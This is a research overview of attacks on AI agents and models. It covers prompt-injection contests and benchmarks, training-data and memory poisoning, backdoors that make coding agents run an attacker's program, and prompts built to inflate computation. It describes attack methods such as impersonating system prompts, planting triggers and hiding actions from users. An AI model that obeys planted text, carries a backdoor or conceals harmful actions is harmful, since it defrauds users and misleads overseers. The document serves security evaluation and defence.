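AgentDojo, a benchmark published by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, tests agents in simulated settings such as an office email account or an online bank. Its 629 security test cases each pair one of 97 user tasks with an attacker's task. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains a planted instruction to send money to another account. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated bank for both payments.

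The agent may pay only the bill, only the attacker, both or neither. If it pays both, the user gets what they asked for and has little reason to investigate. If it pays neither, the attacker steals nothing but still interrupts the user's work. AgentDojo therefore reports three figures: how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds.

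Any fixed collection of attacks goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 per cent. Public contests deal with this by offering prizes for new attacks. NIST considers such contests a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attack. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped with the larger of the recent indirect-injection contests.

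### The 2025 contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest sponsored by several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The prizes totaled $171,800.

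The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the model worked as a medical clerk, and participants had to obtain another patient's records. In another, it sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it charge at least $350. Both called for direct injection. In an indirect attack, a participant might plant text in a log file so that an agent reading the log would change file permissions across a whole system. Automated systems judged each submission first, and experts from the British and American AI institutes ruled on appeals.

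Participants got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. Indirect injection had a much higher success rate than direct injection:

| Type of violation | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuing a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
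| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap appears in every category with figures for both methods, so it is not only due to indirect attacks being aimed at easier categories. The particular scenarios may still explain part of it, because participants chose their own targets and methods, and the contest was not designed to compare the two methods on the same goal.

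Many successful attacks imitated something the model would normally trust, such as a new system prompt, the model's own reasoning or a notice that a new session had begun. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source partly by how it is written. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but Zou and colleagues found no matching improvement in its resistance.

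They also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks produced violations in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. These rates are high partly because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

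### The 2026 contest

Gray Swan later ran a contest devoted to indirect injection, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for and shared $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or controlling a home, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

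Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. They wrote text to fill a gap in one email, file or web page. The agent had a single turn to respond, although it could call several tools within that turn.

In most scenarios (32), an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed the attack from the user. Code checked the agent's tool calls, then a language model scored its final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment. Each score had to be above 7. Seven other scenarios counted only the action, and two counted only the answer.

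Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the other four scenarios, which belonged to an opening round, from these figures. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8 per cent), followed by screen-operating agents (3.1 per cent) and coding agents (2.5 per cent).

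The concealment requirement lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24 per cent of the cases with a harmful action also passed that check.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. This group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results are good evidence for the worry about monoculture, since an attacker who finds a way past a strong model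 can probably reuse it against products built on others.

A model's general ability was again only weakly related to its resistance. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was −0.31, which is not statistically significant in such a small sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but attack success rates of 8.5 and 4.8 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

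### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared

The fall from 27.1 per cent in 2025 to between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent in 2026 does not necessarily show rapid progress, because Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by attempts. If a participant fails three times in a session and then succeeds, the success rate is 100 per cent by session and 25 per cent by attempt.

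Dividing the published totals for 2025, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, gives a success rate of about 3.4 per cent, whereas Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7 per cent. The same calculation for 2026 gives 3.2 per cent, but this is not comparable with the 3.4 per cent for 2025 because the 2025 total mixes direct and indirect attacks.

The tasks also differed. Participants in 2025 could work on a model over several turns and did not have to hide the result from a user. Those in 2026 had one turn and usually had to conceal the attack, but they knew the exact action they needed the model to take. The models were also from different generations, and most of those in 2026 ran with extended reasoning switched off.

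Running the same attacks on an older and a newer model measures progress better, though still imperfectly. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the collected attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference arises because participants had designed some of the attacks specifically for the older model, while nobody had yet had the chance to design any for the newer one.

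### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent. At 8.5 per cent, it is above 99.9 per cent. The attempts need not all target the same person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

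The 2026 contest gives good reason to doubt that attempts are independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. Independent attempts with a 0.5 per cent success rate would have broken about 30 scenarios, but participants broke only 13. An uneven spread of attempts may explain some of the shortfall.

A more basic explanation is that an average rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks work 10 per cent of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never work in the other nineteen. The average rate is 0.5 per cent, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because 19 of the 20 scenarios never allow a success.

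The same pattern appears in figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth.

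Attackers also learn from failure, so a calculation that treats attempts as independent can give too low a figure. In the 2026 contest, successes mostly grew in proportion to attempts, but for several models they rose more steeply for a while, possibly because somebody found a technique that others could reuse. Chance also plays a part, since many attacks that worked once failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The 39 per cent figure is a fair illustration of how quickly small risks can build up, but it does not predict what will happen to a particular mailbox.

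### Developers' own tests

Gray Swan continues to run contests and turns the successful attacks into a benchmark that developers use to test new models. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released. The figures in two system cards from September 2026 are based on contest rounds from the first quarter of that year and from April.

On this benchmark, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt, 0.7 per cent for ten and 1.0 per cent for fifteen. Gray Swan used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which it chose because they had worked across several models. Anthropic used its usual filters for dangerous requests but none of its safeguards specific to prompt injection. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company in the comparison, had a rate of 9.2 per cent for fifteen attempts,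 and most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a rate of 8.5 per cent for fifteen attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also ran that test, but with 1,810 attacks and on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The two companies' results are much more comparable than those of the two contests, but the difference between 1.0 and 8.5 per cent reflects the two setups as well as the two models.

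OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. OpenAI's figures for Astra work out at 0.01 and 0.21 per cent. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, as in the 2025 contest. But OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Astra's low rates may partly reflect learning to resist that particular attacker.

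Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 suggest that the choice of attacker matters a lot. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, Anthropic reused attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with injection safeguards |
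|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web, reused attacks | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios, and in 36 with the safeguards on. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on coding had a success rate of 0.3 per cent after fifteen attempts. Anthropic describes Shade's conditions as highly permissive, because a real attacker can't normally practise on the exact system they will attack. That is a good reason not to treat 57 per cent as a forecast. But the low benchmark figure isn't a good measure of safety either, since someone with more skill or time may find attacks that the benchmark lacks.

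Much of Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came from another safeguard. When a filter detects a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard was meant to prevent misuse of the model, but it also made users easier to attack, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

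The version tested here is already slightly out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next one on 9 November.

### What contests leave out

Contest results can overstate or understate what real attackers can do, because contestants differ from them. Many contestants have experience and practise for weeks, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the 2026 results. Most people who plant an instruction on a web page probably put in less effort. But a criminal group that expects to steal millions can spend far more on one target than a contestant who hopes for a share of $40,000, and it has no reason to publish its best methods.

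Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues saw the conversation and knew the target action, which made their attacks easier than most real ones. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. This slightly overstates the case, because someone else with the same information might have found more effective texts.

The tasks are also artificial. In many of the 2026 scenarios, a language model invented the results of the agent's tool calls. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which drew on transcripts of real work. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these scenarios may have looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, unrealistic test settings may explain some of the higher rates in other scenarios.

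Results for the same model can vary widely between tasks. Attackers often succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running the same model, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate was very probably below 0.05 per cent. However, this estimate applies to one secret, guarded by explicit rules against following instructions in emails, and the challenge did not measure whether the assistant could still do its normal work.

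Contests often test the model without the protections a finished product would have. For the 2026 contest, the organisers asked developers to turn off the filters around their models. A contest can therefore help the kitchen shop choose between models, but the shop would have to attack its own chatbot, with its real tools and limits in place, to learn how much money a planted review could cost it.

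## Experiments with poisoned training data, documents and memory

Poisoned training data, documents or memories can take effect months later, in somebody else's conversation, whereas text planted in the contests usually had to work in the same session the model read it. For the kitchen shop's chatbot, the three kinds of poisoning differ in who can plant the material and how hard it is to remove.

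| Place | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can publish on web pages that the AI company collects, and contractors who write examples for later training | Until the company replaces the model, unless further training weakens the effect first | Train further on clean data, which may not work, or train a new model |
| Document store | Anyone who can write in a source the shop indexes, such as a reviewer, supplier or employee | As long as the index keeps the text | Delete the text from the index |
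| Memory | The customer and, indirectly, the author of anything the model reads during a conversation | Until somebody deletes the note or the software replaces it | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |

The shop can delete a false review in seconds, but first it has to trace a strange answer to it. It can do even less about training data, because it rents the model and never sees what the AI company trained it on.

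### How many poisoned documents a model needs

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in text collected mostly from the web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attack on them requires more documents and is harder to carry out. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

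The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

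They measured gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 200 equally likely tokens. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents never produced a reliable backdoor. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

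250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Poisoned text made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and still learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the lower proportion of poisoned text.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They found the same in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on chosen examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected its success.

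The study does not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour that researchers chose partly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main problem is getting a chosen page into the training data, not producing enough pages, since an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer.

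### Medical misinformation

False medical advice could do more harm than gibberish, and attackers can plant it without a trigger. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team published an experiment on this in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work.

The team altered the Pile, a public training dataset. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. They replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the dataset's text on one of the three fields with these articles. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

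The team then tried much smaller amounts. In *Poison the AI Well*, Tangermann quotes their vaccine result, in which replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. Unpoisoned models make medical mistakes too, so the increase is a better measure of the attack than the overall error rate.

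The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on such tests would not have noticed the problem. The team's remedy checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content, but a hospital would also need to know how often it rejects correct advice.

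The researchers estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2 would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the model in the experiment, so the estimate used 20 times as many articles to keep their share of the training data the same. If Souly and colleagues' finding applied to false beliefs, 2,000 articles might be enough for either model. It may not apply, because clean data contains many true statements about vaccines, and more of them as the dataset grows, but no examples of what to write after an invented trigger phrase.

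### How poisoned material gets into training data

Both experiments began with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get it there. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

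This would have been enough to cause errors. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025 per cent) and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases.

Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in how developers use Wikipedia as training data. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on official snapshots, which capture the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

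The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none. The maintainers of six datasets later published digital fingerprints of their images, which let users discard any picture that has changed. This check also discards harmless images, because even resizing a picture changes its fingerprint. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints.

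Language models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, and many of these have comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training data. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages in a large public web crawl. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed a developer's filters for spam, language and quality. For a randomly chosen page, the chance is therefore

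0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. Both numbers are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments. They also tested the filters of only one open dataset. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues.

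Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison meant to cause gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting may therefore protect well against the attack in the 250-document study but poorly against false statements that look ordinary.

### Whether later training removes the effect

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and prefer better answers. For agents, they may add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic training of this kind, but they found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

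The evidence since then is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the planted bias after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

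Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found nearly the opposite. They trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data to plant a command that downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put at a certain web address, then used clean data in all the later training stages.

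The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request without further action by the attacker.

| Model size | Success with a company name in a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
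| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one produced the command. A rate of 92.7 per cent could mean that as little as 8 per cent of single attempts succeed. That would still be serious for a company whose employees use the agent all day. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

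Later training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the success rate of the largest model was 92.0 per cent after it learned to follow instructions, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The wording of the poison mattered much more. The figures in the table come from documents that described the rule as an ordinary fact, for instance in a technical note. When the researchers instead planted sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the success rate after reinforcement learning was only 3.2 per cent. They suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of response but don't correct a false belief.

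Model size can't explain the conflict with Graf and colleagues' results, since the two studies tested models of overlapping sizes. A more likely explanation is that Graf and colleagues planted an opinion that affected every comparison of two companies, while Hu and colleagues planted a rule for a situation that later training seldom covers. The variety of the poison may also matter, since Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If the first explanation is right, later training should remove biases more easily than backdoors, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison in the same models.

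An outsider would struggle to plant 500,000 documents, so Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that gave Souly and colleagues a reliable gibberish backdoor. This suggests that a harmful action is much harder to plant than gibberish, at least with a rare trigger. But the 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 per cent, so the exact figure is unreliable.

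Poison planted at a later stage can also survive. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on the worked examples that developers use to teach a model to reason. Preference training on 10,000 samples of mathematical reasoning reduced the attack's success rate in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the rate stayed above 50 per cent and the model got worse at its normal tasks. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning also failed to undo the damage in the medical study. Developers therefore can't count on ordinary later training to clean a poisoned model. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which works regardless of the trigger.

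### Planted documents

An attacker who poisons a document store doesn't have to influence training. The planted text only has to meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The software must fetch the text when a user asks the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer.

The software fetches only the few texts that best match the question, so a poisoned text must match the question closely and also lead the model to the false answer. These two conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would match it well but give the model no false answer to copy. Zou and colleagues solved this by writing each text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

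Researchers planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions in one dataset, although the attacker could not see the collection, the retrieval software or the model. The size of the collection offers little protection because the planted texts compete only with the few others that closely match the question. If the software fetches five texts per question, all five may be the attacker's.

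An attacker could post a fake review on the shop's website that gives the refund period for kettles as 90 days, in words close to those of a customer's question. A filter that looks for commands would miss the review because it contains no instructions. Zou and colleagues also tested two defences, rewording users' questions and filtering out texts with unusual perplexity, and found neither sufficient. Attackers can also plant documents that make a model refuse to answer.

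Five planted texts per question is a lot if an attacker wants to cover many questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one and reports better results than existing attacks on several research datasets. In both studies, the attacker chooses the questions in advance and can get texts into the collection. A real shop's customers word their questions in ways the attacker has to guess, and the shop may moderate reviews or rank its own policy above them. The 97 per cent figure is good evidence that retrieval software and models don't reliably reject a false text, but a poor estimate of how often a fake review would mislead this shop's customers.

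### Planted memories

A chatbot with a memory can turn something it reads once into something it uses repeatedly. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes the process with two formulas. When session *t* ends, the software updates the memory *M* using the record of that session, *τ*:

*M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t* − 1), *τ*(*t*))

Before each session, it fetches the notes *c* that seem relevant to the user's new request, *x*:

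*c*(*t*) = *ρ*(*M*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about kettles in March, and the model reads a review with a planted line that names a certain brand as the customer's favourite. The line is now in the session's record, and the software may save it as a note. When the customer asks for a toaster in April, the software fetches the note and the chatbot recommends that brand. The planted preference is then in the April record too, so the software may save it again. The attacker doesn't have to contact the customer or change anything in April. Some companies have already tried to plant promotional memories this way.

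An attack on an agent's memory can fail because memory software often saves only what seems important and splits a conversation into separate notes. The software may drop the planted line or separate a trigger from the behaviour it should cause. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to get through this process. In the best result, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and the agents remained as accurate as before on ordinary requests. The attack also withstood a filter for unusual text and a defence that rewords text.

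*InjecMEM* (2026) poisoned an agent's memory in one interaction, without direct access to the stored notes. The attack changed later answers on a chosen topic, left most other answers unchanged and kept working as ordinary memories built up. However, the attacker in this experiment talks to the agent whose memory they want to poison. If the shop keeps separate notes for each customer, a hostile customer would mostly spoil their own recommendations. The attack is more dangerous when many users share one memory, or when the attacker can get the same text to the model through a review or an email.

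Some agents store records of past tasks and imitate them when a similar task comes up. *MemoryGraft* (2025) exploits this by planting false records, which don't have to contain a trigger or an instruction. In the shop, a false record might describe an earlier refund that the chatbot paid without checking the order. The next time a customer asked for a refund, the chatbot could skip the check again because that seemed to have worked before.

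*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, found that existing defences against prompt injection cover them only partly. One likely reason is that a filter may check a review when the model first reads it but not a note the chatbot wrote itself. The study also found that saving and fetching notes more freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but gives attackers more openings. The shop could avoid much of the risk by saving only facts from its own order records, but its chatbot would then forget most of what customers tell it. If it saves more, it should record where each note came from. Memory software can merge notes or use them to write new ones, so deleting the original planted line may leave its effects in place.

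## Experiments that exhaust or silence an AI system

An attacker can interrupt an AI system by making it too slow or expensive to run, or so restrictive that it turns honest customers away. Some methods are crude, such as flooding a chat service with traffic, blocking a robotaxi's path or planting a web page that exceeds the model's input limit. Others exploit the fact that the computation an AI request needs depends on its content.

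A shop's web server does about the same amount of work each time it sends out a product page. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so two questions of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. An attacker can exploit this for almost no money. If a planted review makes the kitchen shop's chatbot do extra work, honest customers trigger that work by asking about the kettle, and the shop pays the AI company for the tokens.

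Suppose the chatbot normally uses 500 tokens per request, and planted text raises that to 10,000 for some requests. The shop pays $10 per million tokens, the hardware can produce 10,000 tokens a second, and each active customer sends one request a minute.

| Share of requests stretched | Average tokens per request | Cost of 100,000 requests | Customers the hardware can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $500 | 1,200 |
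| 5% | 975 | $975 | 615 |
| All | 10,000 | $10,000 | 60 |

An attacker who reaches only one request in twenty nearly doubles the bill and halves the number of customers the chatbot can serve. The last column is calculated as if every token took up the same share of the hardware, which is only roughly true.

### Inputs that maximise computation

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, introduced inputs designed to use as much time and energy as possible. They found two reasons why inputs of equal length can require different amounts. First, the number of tokens can differ. A common tokeniser splits "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens, but one typing mistake raises the number to 7, and a string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes can produce 16. An odd input can also lead to a longer output. Second, some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications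 by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy.

When the researchers had access to a model's learned parameters, they could search for sponge examples using gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers. Otherwise they used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random inputs, measures how long the model takes to process each one, and combines the slowest to make new ones. Sponge examples often made language models use about 30 times as much time and energy. The effect on image models was smaller, so the robotaxi's vision system may be less vulnerable to this attack.

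They also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The attack can therefore work on a commercial product, but they timed only their own requests, so the test doesn't show whether other customers had to wait. They also assumed that nobody limits how many queries an attacker can send. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that searching for such inputs without access to the model can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the idea to low-power networks that communicate in brief pulses.

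### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of tokens that the user never sees. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) lengthened this working by planting a decoy problem in the articles a model used to answer a question. The planted text gave the model a reason to solve the problem and leave it out of the answer. The user still got an answer to the original question and had no obvious cause for suspicion.

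The hardest problems weren't the best decoys. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues think long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because the model keeps going back to correct itself.

They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, FreshQA and SQuAD. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for five of the models.

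| Model | FreshQA, no attack | FreshQA, attack | SQuAD, no attack | SQuAD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 150 | 2,940 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 160 | 6,120 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 140 | 2,870 |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 260 | 3,490 |

The decoy made o1 use about 7,000 more tokens on both SQuAD and FreshQA. This was a 13-fold increase on FreshQA but a 46-fold increase on SQuAD, the largest found, because SQuAD questions normally need very little reasoning. Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points.

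Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. In the worst case, OpenCode's reasoning rose from 722 to 9,175 tokens and Claude Code's from 225 to 622. The finished programs passed all their tests. Newer models weren't more resistant. On FreshQA, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini 2,180.

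### Loops of tool calls

Developers can limit the length of a single answer, but an agent may produce many outputs while it works on one request. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a hostile tool server, a program that answers an agent's tool calls. The server kept replying that the job was only partly done and that the agent must call again with a long piece of text. After several rounds, it returned the genuine result.

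Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two sets of tasks. On one set, the attack raised Mistral Large's average output from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. On the other, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 260 to 81,830, and the model still completed the task 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent without the attack. Programs that check conversations for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, probably because they contained no harmful text. The tests used a simulator and simple tasks that needed only one tool, so the increases may differ in commercial agents.

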